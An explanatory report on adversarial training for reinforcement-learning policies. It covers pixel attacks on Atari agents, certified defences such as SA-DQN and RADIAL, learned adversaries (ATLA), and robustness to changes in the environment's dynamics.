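# Adversarial training and three kinds of robustness in neural policies

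## Neural policies and what it means to train them against an adversary

A neural policy is a neural network that maps an agent's observations to actions. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, with the screen as its observation and a joystick move as its action, or a controller that reads a robot's joint sensors and sends torque commands to the motors. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time. Adversarial training adds disturbances chosen to hurt the agent's performance, and the network has to learn despite them. In this report, standard training means reinforcement learning without an adversary, often called "vanilla" training in papers.

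Adversarial training aims to produce a robust policy, but researchers use "robust" to mean several things. A policy may withstand an attack too faint to see and still fail on a new level of the same game. How far these kinds of robustness go together is partly a question of definition and partly an empirical one, and both require some background first.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and gives the agent a reward r. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode (such as one full game). The discount factor γ,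 which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In practice, the agent rarely sees the state directly and instead receives an observation, which may leave things out. A single screenshot of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the emulator holds internal memory that no player sees. This difference matters because an adversary can tamper with the observation without changing the state.

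To choose well, an agent needs some estimate of what each action is worth. The action-value function, or Q-function, supplies it: Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Its values have to agree with one another from one step to the next, a condition known as the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

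In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state it leads to.

### From an Atari screen to a joystick move

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), to estimate these values directly from pixels. Their program takes the 210 × 160 colour picture from the game, turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. It stacks the last four such pictures, which makes motion visible, and feeds the stack to the network. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, a further layer combines them, and the network outputs an estimate of Q for each of the game's 4 to 18 legal actions. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate and repeats it for a few frames before choosing again.

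During training the agent sometimes moves at random to find out what other actions do. The algorithm stores past moves in a memory, samples from it at random, and slightly adjusts the weights to bring the left side of the Bellman equation closer to the right side. Tested on seven Atari games, the method beat all earlier approaches on six and a human expert on three. Two years later, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that a DQN had outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games.

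The researchers used the same architecture and settings for every game, which was a large part of the achievement. But *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network whose weights were trained for one game could not play another well. A high score in the training environment is therefore little evidence of how well a policy will perform elsewhere.

In a policy-gradient agent, the network outputs action probabilities directly, and training makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to move the policy very far in any one update. The paper tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

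### One frame of Pong

A DQN's action depends only on which of its outputs is largest, and the largest may be only slightly above the next. As a made-up example, suppose that in one frame of Pong the network gives 0.62 to "down" and 0.60 to "stay". The ball is coming in low, so "down" is right. Any change that raises "stay" by more than 0.02 relative to "down" keeps the paddle where it is, and the agent loses the point.

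Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, produced shifts of this kind with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a technique from image classification. The method computes how a loss would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever direction counts against the action the network currently prefers:

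η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where η is the change to the image x and J is the loss. A DQN poses a small technical problem here, because its choice jumps from one action to the next and so leaves no slope to follow. Huang and colleagues got round it by converting the Q-values into smooth probabilities for the purpose of the attack.

Such small changes work because there are so many pixels. If the network were a linear function, the attack would change its output by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The input to a DQN has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 entries, and the attack changes each one so that their effects on the output add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected a Pong agent's score, while FGSM succeeded at much lower levels.

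In Huang and colleagues' Pong example, the DQN picks a good action on the original frame but a different one on the altered frame, so it misses the ball and loses the point. They ran the attack on four games and three training algorithms. With ε = 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, it cut the return by half or more in many cases. Neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, about 0.004, so the altered and original frames become identical when stored in that format. An attacker would therefore have to change the numbers just before they enter the network, because a screen is too coarse to show the difference.

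Two further results from the same experiments suggest that the attack is more than a curiosity. An adversary without access to the agent's weights could compute the perturbation on a separately trained network and still considerably reduce the agent's performance, though by less than an adversary with access. And when Huang and colleagues let the attack change a few pixels by a lot, the best perturbation in the Pong example drew a fake ball below the real one. A person would notice the fake ball and might well be fooled by it too.

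Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, because a wrong action leads to a different state and the agent has to continue from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbations that cascade through an episode and compound over time. In its example, an agent that briefly loses nearly all its information can recover on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing a narrow bridge virtually impossible.

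Kos and Song found the same unevenness in Pong. They attacked their agent only in frames where its own value estimate was high, meaning it was close to scoring. This attack was very effective with about 120 perturbed frames per episode, while attacking every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect. The number of perturbed frames is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and an average over frames can hide the few decisions that matter.

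Both papers date from 2017, and Kos and Song describe them as concurrent and independent. Huang and colleagues claimed to be the first to study adversarial examples shown to a reinforcement-learning agent at test time. That claim is debatable. In their 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir, whose paper also dates from 2017, with showing that DQNs were vulnerable before Huang's group confirmed it.

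Kos and Song also tried to make the Pong agent more robust by continuing its training with either random noise or FGSM perturbations injected into every frame. Afterwards it withstood FGSM, including perturbations larger than those it had trained on. They then plotted which action the network chose at points around a single frame. The map was as fragmented as before the retraining, perhaps more so. The plot covers one frame from one agent in one game, and Kos and Song call their retraining results preliminary. Still, it is an early hint that an agent can get better at withstanding an attack without choosing actions more consistently across nearby inputs.

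### Training as a max-min problem

For classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. An inner problem finds the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest, and an outer problem finds the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. For a policy one wants a high return instead of a low loss, so the signs turn round:

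$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in B}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\mid\pi,\xi\right]$$

Here ξ is the adversary, B is the set of disturbances it may use, τ is the course of an episode and R(τ) is the return. In the inner part of the formula, the policy is fixed and the adversary picks whatever in B lowers the expected return most. In the outer part, training searches for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return.

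Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. Some methods attack each observation with FGSM, or with a stronger version that takes several small steps (projected gradient descent, PGD), and train on the perturbed observations. Others train a second agent as the adversary. SA-DQN and RADIAL, two methods for Atari agents and simulated robots, include the worst case in the loss. When training relies on an attack, the policy is trained only on perturbations that attack can find, and Kos and Song warned that their retrained agent might still be vulnerable to slower, more thorough attacks.

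The set B decides what the training is for. If it is very large, the adversary can ruin any plan and the agent learns to give up. Schott and Gherbi's group show this in a small gridworld with one rewarded goal and a number of deadly cells, where the classical worst-case algorithm becomes so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal. If B is very small, the agent meets nothing it could not already handle. For image inputs B is usually a perturbation budget, the largest change ε that the adversary may make to any one pixel. But an adversary can control other things:

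- It may alter observations, as in the Pong attacks. Schott, Delas and colleagues note that such a change affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision.
- It may apply forces or change the physics. An adversary can turn the steering wheel slightly further than the policy commanded, or push on a simulated robot; *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the surface of a road and the distribution of a robot's mass. These disturbances change the next state even when the agent's decision stays the same.
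- It may choose the environment. Active Domain Randomization, which Mehta and colleagues published in 2020, looks for the worst overall setting of a simulator's parameters, where other methods disturb each step separately.
- It may be an opponent in a game for two, restricted to legal moves. It cannot touch a pixel directly, but it can walk into the agent's field of view and behave strangely there.

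Calling a policy "adversarially trained" is therefore informative only if we also say what the adversary was allowed to do. Even a perfect solution to the max-min problem gives guarantees only for disturbances in B. If training against faint pixel changes also helps with a brighter screen or a slippery floor, the explanation has to come from how networks learn, because the formula doesn't provide one.

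### Different notions of robustness

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared Atari agents given standard training with agents trained against pixel changes of at most 1/255. Korkmaz examined both the smallest perturbations that change each agent's action and how sensitive each agent is to single pixels. Korkmaz offered the results as an initial step towards understanding how adversarial training relates to "different notions of robustness for neural policies".

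"Distribution shift" can mean different things in different papers. Korkmaz uses "worst-case distributional shift" to mean bounded changes to the pixels. In the survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues, distribution shift means changes in the environment's dynamics between training and deployment, which are a much bigger disturbance and usually not designed to hurt the agent. Two papers can therefore both claim robustness to shift after testing different things, so the three kinds of robustness need separate names.

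Small-perturbation robustness means keeping the return high under every input change within the perturbation budget. Shift robustness means keeping the return high when the observations, dynamics or task layout at test time differ from those in training. Feature robustness means relying on input features that stay informative about good actions when the input or environment changes.

An experimenter can test small-perturbation robustness and shift robustness by letting the agent play and recording its score, although no number of games covers every possible perturbation. Feature robustness is harder to test because it concerns which features of the picture the agent uses to choose its actions, and two agents with the same score may use different features.

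## Robustness to small input perturbations

In the Pong attacks the ball stayed where it was, and only the agent's picture of it changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds one thing to the ordinary decision process: for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. Each time step then runs as follows:

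1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of ν(s), which is all it sees.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state according to a and the true state s.

Their example is a car that finds its position by GPS. An error in the reading doesn't move the car, but a route planned from the wrong position can take it into a wall. The worst-case value of a policy π is the return it can expect against the most damaging adversary:

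$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))\right]$$

A policy has small-perturbation robustness if its worst-case return under small input perturbations is still high. Changes to friction, a robot's mass or the layout of a level fall outside this definition because they alter the true state or how it evolves.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

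To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a way of turning thousands of pixel changes into a single number. Two norms are common. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, so it also depends on how many entries change.

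Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 28,224 entries of a DQN's input by 1/255. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an ℓ2 size of √28,224/255 = 168/255, or about 0.66. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 therefore allows a faint change across the whole screen but rules out adding a fake ball. An ℓ2 budget of 0.66 allows the same faint change, but it also lets the attacker change a single entry by 0.66.

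Zhang and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm, so B(s), called an ε-ball, is the set of all observations that differ from s by at most ε in every entry. For Atari games, they set ε to 1/255. For simulated robots, they first rescale the sensor readings to a common range, and ε is typically 0.05 to 0.15. These values are not comparable with the Atari value, which applies to pixels.

### Fragile policies without a neural network

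A policy can be fragile even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues describe an environment with three states, two actions and a reward of at most 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy earns a return of 100. An adversary that can show the policy any state in place of the true one can make it choose wrongly at every step, which reduces the return to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 50 with or without the adversary. They use this example to prove that a deterministic policy may not be good enough under attack, and that sometimes no single policy is best from every state.

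A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, made the same point with a gridworld. They stored the policy in a table and let the adversary misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent, which had always reached its goal, now repeatedly walked into a trap. They distinguished two weaknesses: a network may give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs, and a policy may make no allowance for unreliable observations. SA-DQN and RADIAL address the first weakness, and ATLA, a later method, addresses the second.

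### SA-DQN: a penalty for changeable actions

If an agent's actions barely change when its observations do, an adversary who controls only the observations has little power. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an adversary can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the policy's action probabilities (measured from 0, no change, to 1, no overlap). With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. In the three-state example, where no policy can earn more than 100, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the action probabilities change by less than about 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to keep actions stable, but in practice an engineer can't use it to work out how much return is safe.

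SA-DQN turns the idea into a penalty in the training loss. For each frame s in a batch, the algorithm notes the action a* that the network prefers on the clean frame. It then looks for the frame ŝ in the ε-ball on which some other action gets furthest ahead of a*, and adds that lead to the loss:

$$\sum_s\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\;Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*),\;-c\right\}$$

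The earlier Pong frame gives 0.62 for "down" and 0.60 for "stay". If the worst frame in the ball gives 0.58 for "down" and 0.63 for "stay", the penalty is 0.05. Training reduces the penalty until "down" leads by at least c, a small positive constant, on every frame in the ball. A larger lead doesn't reduce the penalty further.

The worst frame is hard to find. PGD can search for it but may miss it, and so underestimate the penalty. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the penalty, most simply with interval bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives lower and upper bounds for each Q-value, and no perturbation within the budget can push the value outside them.

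Interval bounds are safe but loose, because the calculation assumes that each quantity varies independently. If x₁ can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the calculation gives x₁ − x₁ a range of −0.2 to 0.2, even though it is always 0. Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with a convex relaxation, a tighter method that takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally.

"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" trained agents on four Atari games and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. In Pong, the attack reduced a standard DQN's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. In Freeway, it reduced the score from 34 to 0. SA-DQN with the convex relaxation scored 21 in Pong and 30 in Freeway under the same attack. It also scored 30 in Freeway without an attack, so robust training lowered its score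 there by four points compared with the standard DQN.

They also tested an older method from Behzadan and Munir, which attacks half of the training frames and leaves the loss unchanged. Agents trained this way still fell to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, so exposure to attacks during training was evidently not enough to make them robust.

### RADIAL: penalising overlap between actions

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built a different loss on the same kind of bounds. Their method, RADIAL, uses plain interval bound propagation. It mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one, which for a DQN is

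$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\right)\right]$$

Here a is the action taken and y runs over the alternatives. Q_diff(y) is the amount by which a is better than y on the clean frame, or 0 if a isn't better. A bar above marks an upper bound, and a bar below marks a lower bound. The loss is positive whenever the best case for y comes too close to the worst case for a.

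Suppose that on a clean frame Q(up) = 3.0 and Q(down) = 2.4, and the agent goes up. The interval bounds are 2.6 to 3.4 for "up" and 2.1 to 2.8 for "down":

- The difference on the clean frame is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6.
- The required margin is half of that, 0.3.
- The overlap term is 2.8 − 2.6 + 0.3 = 0.5.
- The loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

If further training tightens the bounds to 2.85 to 3.15 for "up" and 2.3 to 2.5 for "down", the overlap term becomes 2.5 − 2.85 + 0.3 = −0.05, which the formula replaces with 0, so the loss is zero. The lowest possible value for "up" now exceeds the highest possible value for "down", which is a certificate that no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

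Multiplying by the difference in value gives more weight to overlaps with much worse actions. If "down" were worth 2.98, an overlap term of 0.5 would add only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the loss, so the network could switch between two nearly equal actions with little penalty. SA-DQN has no such weighting and tries to keep the preferred action unchanged in every frame.

Oikarinen and colleagues retested SA-DQN alongside their own agents, all trained at ε = 1/255. The last column gives the share of decisions during play that are certified as robust to perturbations up to that size.

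| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 29.1 | 0.998 |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
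| | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,130.0 | 0.976 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 0.981 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0.602 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 0.994 |

At the perturbation size used in training, SA-DQN and RADIAL score much the same in Pong and RoadRunner, and RADIAL is somewhat ahead in the other two games. At five times that size, the gap can be huge. In Pong, SA-DQN loses almost every point, even though all its decisions were certified robust at 1/255. A claim of robustness to small perturbations therefore means little without the perturbation size. RADIAL also took less time to train, 17 hours compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

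The standard DQN is a rather weak baseline. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained an agent without an adversary using A3C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. This agent kept its perfect score in Pong at 3/255 and nearly all of its score in BankHeist at 1/255. They suggest that its slightly different network and more random training explain its robustness. They also note that PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, without checking that the new action is worse. RADIAL's score in Freeway rose slightly under attack.

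They also applied the loss to simulated robots and unseen levels of Procgen games, but they say it doesn't address changing environment conditions.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a DQN proves that a given network prefers the same action everywhere in the ε-ball around a given frame, where ε is the perturbation budget. If every frame of an episode has a certificate, the adversary can't change any action, so it can't change the episode's return either. Zhang and colleagues could make this argument for Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested, because the game starts at random and nobody can try all the possible starts.

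If some frames lack a certificate, the reasoning becomes much harder, because one would have to play out every action the adversary might cause, and each leads to a different future. With two possible actions in each of 20 frames, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) courses of play to examine.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this with an estimate called greedy worst-case reward. In each frame, they work out which actions the bounds leave possible and take the one with the lowest Q-value. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scores 0 by this estimate but 44,300 under PGD. It is hard to tell where the true worst case falls between these scores, because PGD may have missed stronger attacks and the loose bounds may allow actions that no real perturbation could produce.

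A lack of certificates doesn't show that an agent is fragile. When Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with PGD instead of the convex relaxation, the agent still scored 21 in Pong under attack. Its certification rate was 0 in all four games because that training did not tighten the bounds.

A certificate also does not show that the action is good, because a policy that pressed the same button in every frame would have a perfect certification rate at any perturbation budget.

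In a footnote, Oikarinen and colleagues decline to use the field's usual name for such methods, "certified defense", which they call misleading because the methods can't provide certificates on unseen data. They are right that training can't guarantee a certificate for the next frame, but one can still run the calculation when that frame arrives. This works even if an adversary has already altered the frame, because the true frame lies within ε of the altered one and a certificate would cover both.

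Korkmaz appears to pose a more direct challenge, reporting that perturbations within the bound of SA-DQN's certified defence can overcome it. Korkmaz attacked agents playing RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, and kept only perturbations below 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

In RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues certified 47.5% of SA-DQN's actions, and Oikarinen and colleagues measured a rate of 60.2%. An attack may therefore succeed in the remaining 40% to 53% of frames without contradicting any proof. In BankHeist the rates are 98.4% and 97.6%, so about one frame in fifty is uncertified.

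Freeway is the hard case because both groups report a rate of 1.000. If a perturbation within the budget changed the action on a certified frame, the certificate would be wrong. But there are more ordinary explanations. Korkmaz doesn't say whether the agent was trained with the convex relaxation or with PGD, and the PGD version has no certificates. The attacked frames may also have come from a different training run, or been among the few uncertified frames that rounding to three decimals can hide.

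Korkmaz gives no success rate for the attack and doesn't check whether the attacked frames had certificates, so the results don't refute any particular certificate. But they show that "SA-DQN is certified at 1/255" is a misleading summary, because it suggests that every action is safe.

### ATLA: a second agent as the adversary

PGD and the losses built on bounds treat each frame separately. An adversary that plans ahead could choose a perturbation that does no immediate harm but steers the agent into trouble later. Zhang and colleagues showed how to train such an adversary. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which its action is the perturbation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train it without access to the agent's weights.

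Tests of the learned adversary used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On Ant, a four-legged robot, with ε = 0.15, an agent trained with standard PPO scored 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 268, and the robot almost stopped moving. The learned adversary cut it to −872 by making the robot run backwards. SA-PPO, which applies the idea of SA-DQN to PPO, had seemed fairly safe with 3,412 under the earlier attack, but it scored only 2,511 under the new one, which shows that testing against a weaker attack can overstate an agent's robustness.

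Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses this adversary to train the agent:

1. The agent plays against the current adversary, which stays fixed, and PPO updates the agent.
2. The adversary then plays against the updated agent, which stays fixed, and PPO updates the adversary.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends.

An agent facing a fixed adversary can't trust any single observation, so remembering earlier ones helps. If a sensor reading shows that a leg has suddenly jumped to a new position, earlier readings may show that it couldn't have moved that far. In the gridworld, a policy with a memory of just eight internal states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

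They trained 21 agents for each method and robot, attacked each agent in six ways, and reported the scores of the agent with median robustness. Each cell gives that agent's score without an attack, followed by its lowest score under any of the six attacks.

| Robot | ε | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
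| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination in the last column does best under attack on all four robots, which supports the idea that the network and the policy are separate sources of weakness. On Ant, which has 111 sensor values compared with 11 or 17 for the others, ATLA without the penalty scores only 716. An LSTM agent with standard training scored −513 on Ant, so memory alone achieves little. Even the best Hopper agent loses almost half its score under attack, and its results vary widely between episodes. ATLA's adversary alters only sensor readings, so these scores don't measure how the robots cope with changed physics.

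ATLA also takes twice as many training steps because it alternates between training the agent and the adversary, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out. Earlier versions worked only with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's recent play and can't keep reusing older experience. The paper proposes an off-policy alternative.

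### Attack strength that depends on the state

All these methods train with a budget that is the same in every state. In their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues argue that it should vary, as in their example of the narrow bridge. They limit the damage an attack may do instead of fixing its size. For an action a in state s, the best return still achievable under the attack must satisfy

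$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

where Q_clean is the best return without an attack and Q_worst is the best return against the most damaging adversary. Suppose these are 10 and 2. With α = 0.3, the attack has to leave a return of at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 within reach. Setting α to 0 allows the full worst case, and setting it to 1 allows no loss at all.

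Schott and colleagues' method separates the direction of a perturbation from its magnitude. A second network, a critic, estimates the expected return at each magnitude, and the algorithm uses these estimates to choose the magnitude for the current state. They report that, for intermediate values of α, the resulting policies withstand perturbations of a wide range of magnitudes and still perform well without an attack. In their experiments, the method outperformed training with a fixed magnitude and training with random magnitudes.

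The guarantee in the definition concerns the best possible policy against each attack, and nobody knows that policy for a large problem. In deep reinforcement learning, whether an attack preserves the intended share of the return therefore depends on how accurate the critic is. The approach is meant to keep the task learnable while the adversary attacks, and it does not produce certificates.

### Certified lower bounds on return

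Small-perturbation robustness is defined in terms of return, but SA-DQN's certificates apply to single actions. Other work certifies the return directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this approach to settings where bad outcomes matter more than the average return.

These methods add random Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it. An adversary's perturbation then only shifts the centre of the distribution of possible inputs. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so the probabilities of different trajectories can't change much. Li and colleagues relax this limit on the change in probabilities into a convex optimisation problem, whose solution gives a lower bound on the policy's performance.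 The bound applies to the policy with noise added, and the original network may do better or worse.

Earlier certificates of this kind put a floor under the expected return. Li and colleagues use the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where R is the return and a negative β expresses aversion to risk. Suppose one policy always earns 90, and another earns 80 or 120 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 100. With β = −0.1, however, its utility is only about 87, so a cautious operator would choose the steady 90.

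Their budget also differs from SA-DQN's in that it limits the total perturbation over a whole episode, and it covers ℓp norms such as ℓ2 but excludes ℓ∞. Shifting every entry of one Atari input by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.66, and doing so for n frames produces one of 0.66 × √n. An ℓ2 budget of 1 for the episode would be used up after two frames, whereas SA-DQN's adversary may make such a change in every frame. A certified return is a stronger kind of guarantee than a certified action, but here it applies to a much more limited attacker.

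Li and colleagues tested the method on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bound, especially when the perturbation budget was large. Too much risk aversion lowered it again because the policies became too conservative.

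## Robustness to distributional shift

SA-DQN, RADIAL and ATLA assume that an adversary makes small changes to the observation but does not change the environment. A walking robot trained on carpet has a different problem when it must cross ice. Its sensors are accurate, but the movements that used to carry it forward now make its feet slip. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* to explain why a policy should keep working when the environment differs from the one it trained in. Such a difference can be large and last for the whole episode, and it need not be designed to do harm.

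### Where a shift enters the loop

At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark, classify shifts by the point at which they enter this loop:

- An observation shift changes what reaches the policy. A joint sensor may read two degrees too high, or a camera's picture may become brighter.
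- An action shift changes the command on its way to the motors. A worn motor may deliver only 80% of the torque that the policy asks for.
- A dynamics shift changes how the world responds to the same action, as when ice replaces carpet or the robot picks up a heavy load.
- A delay makes the policy act on an old observation, or makes the motors carry out an old command. If a robot chooses an action every 20 milliseconds and its commands arrive two steps late, the motors are always carrying out a decision made 40 milliseconds earlier. A robot that has to keep its balance may fall over.
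- A semantic shift changes the meaning or layout of the scene, for example by moving the goal.

Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) give a simple case of a changed layout in *CROP*. They trained agents in a single 7 × 9 gridworld, where reaching the target earned 50 points, each step subtracted 1, and stepping into a hole subtracted 50 and ended the episode. They then tested the agents in a shifted grid not seen in training. The rules were the same, but an agent that had only memorised its route could now walk into a hole.

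The categories overlap. Chen and colleagues class lighting, colour and blur as semantic shifts, although these mainly change the observation. Moving an object may also change the dynamics and the reward. They list changes to the reward signal as a sixth source, but a policy that has finished learning doesn't use the reward, so changing it can affect the policy's score but not its actions.

"Robust to friction" can also mean different things depending on how testers change friction. They may set it to one new value for the whole test, vary it at random, or let an adversary choose it, and they may change mass and delay at the same time.

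### Average and worst-case performance

Suppose an engineer tests two walking policies at ten levels of friction. Policy A scores 105 at eight levels, 60 at the ninth and 0 at the tenth, where it falls over immediately. Policy B scores 80 at every level. A has the higher average, 90 against 80, but its worst score is 0, while B's is 80.

Which policy is better depends on how often the robot will meet the slippery floor and how serious a fall would be. Averaging performance across friction levels requires a probability for each level, which the engineer may not know. Finding the worst case requires only a list of levels, but one unrealistic level can determine the result.

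Pinto and colleagues use a measure that lies between the two, conditional value at risk:

$$\rho_{\text{RC}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\rho\mid\rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right]$$

ρ is the expected return in one environment and Q_α is its α-quantile, so the formula averages over the worst fraction α of environments. With α = 0.2, policy A scores (0 + 60)/2 = 30 and policy B scores 80. The measure equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and gets closer to the worst case as α decreases.

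### The robust decision process

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the worst-case version for problems in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. They replace the single transition model of an ordinary decision process with a set 𝒫 of possible models. The aim is a policy that does well under the worst of them:

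$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the max-min problem of adversarial training, with the adversary choosing how the world behaves. If every state s and action a has its own set 𝒫(s,a) of possible next-state distributions, the best policy satisfies a robust form of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

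Say a robot can either run or walk across a floor. Running earns 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls, while walking always earns 7. Trials suggest that the robot stays upright 80% of the time when it runs, which gives running an expected reward of 8, so an ordinary planner runs. If the true probability could be as low as 60%, the expected reward for running is 6 in the worst case, so the robust planner walks.

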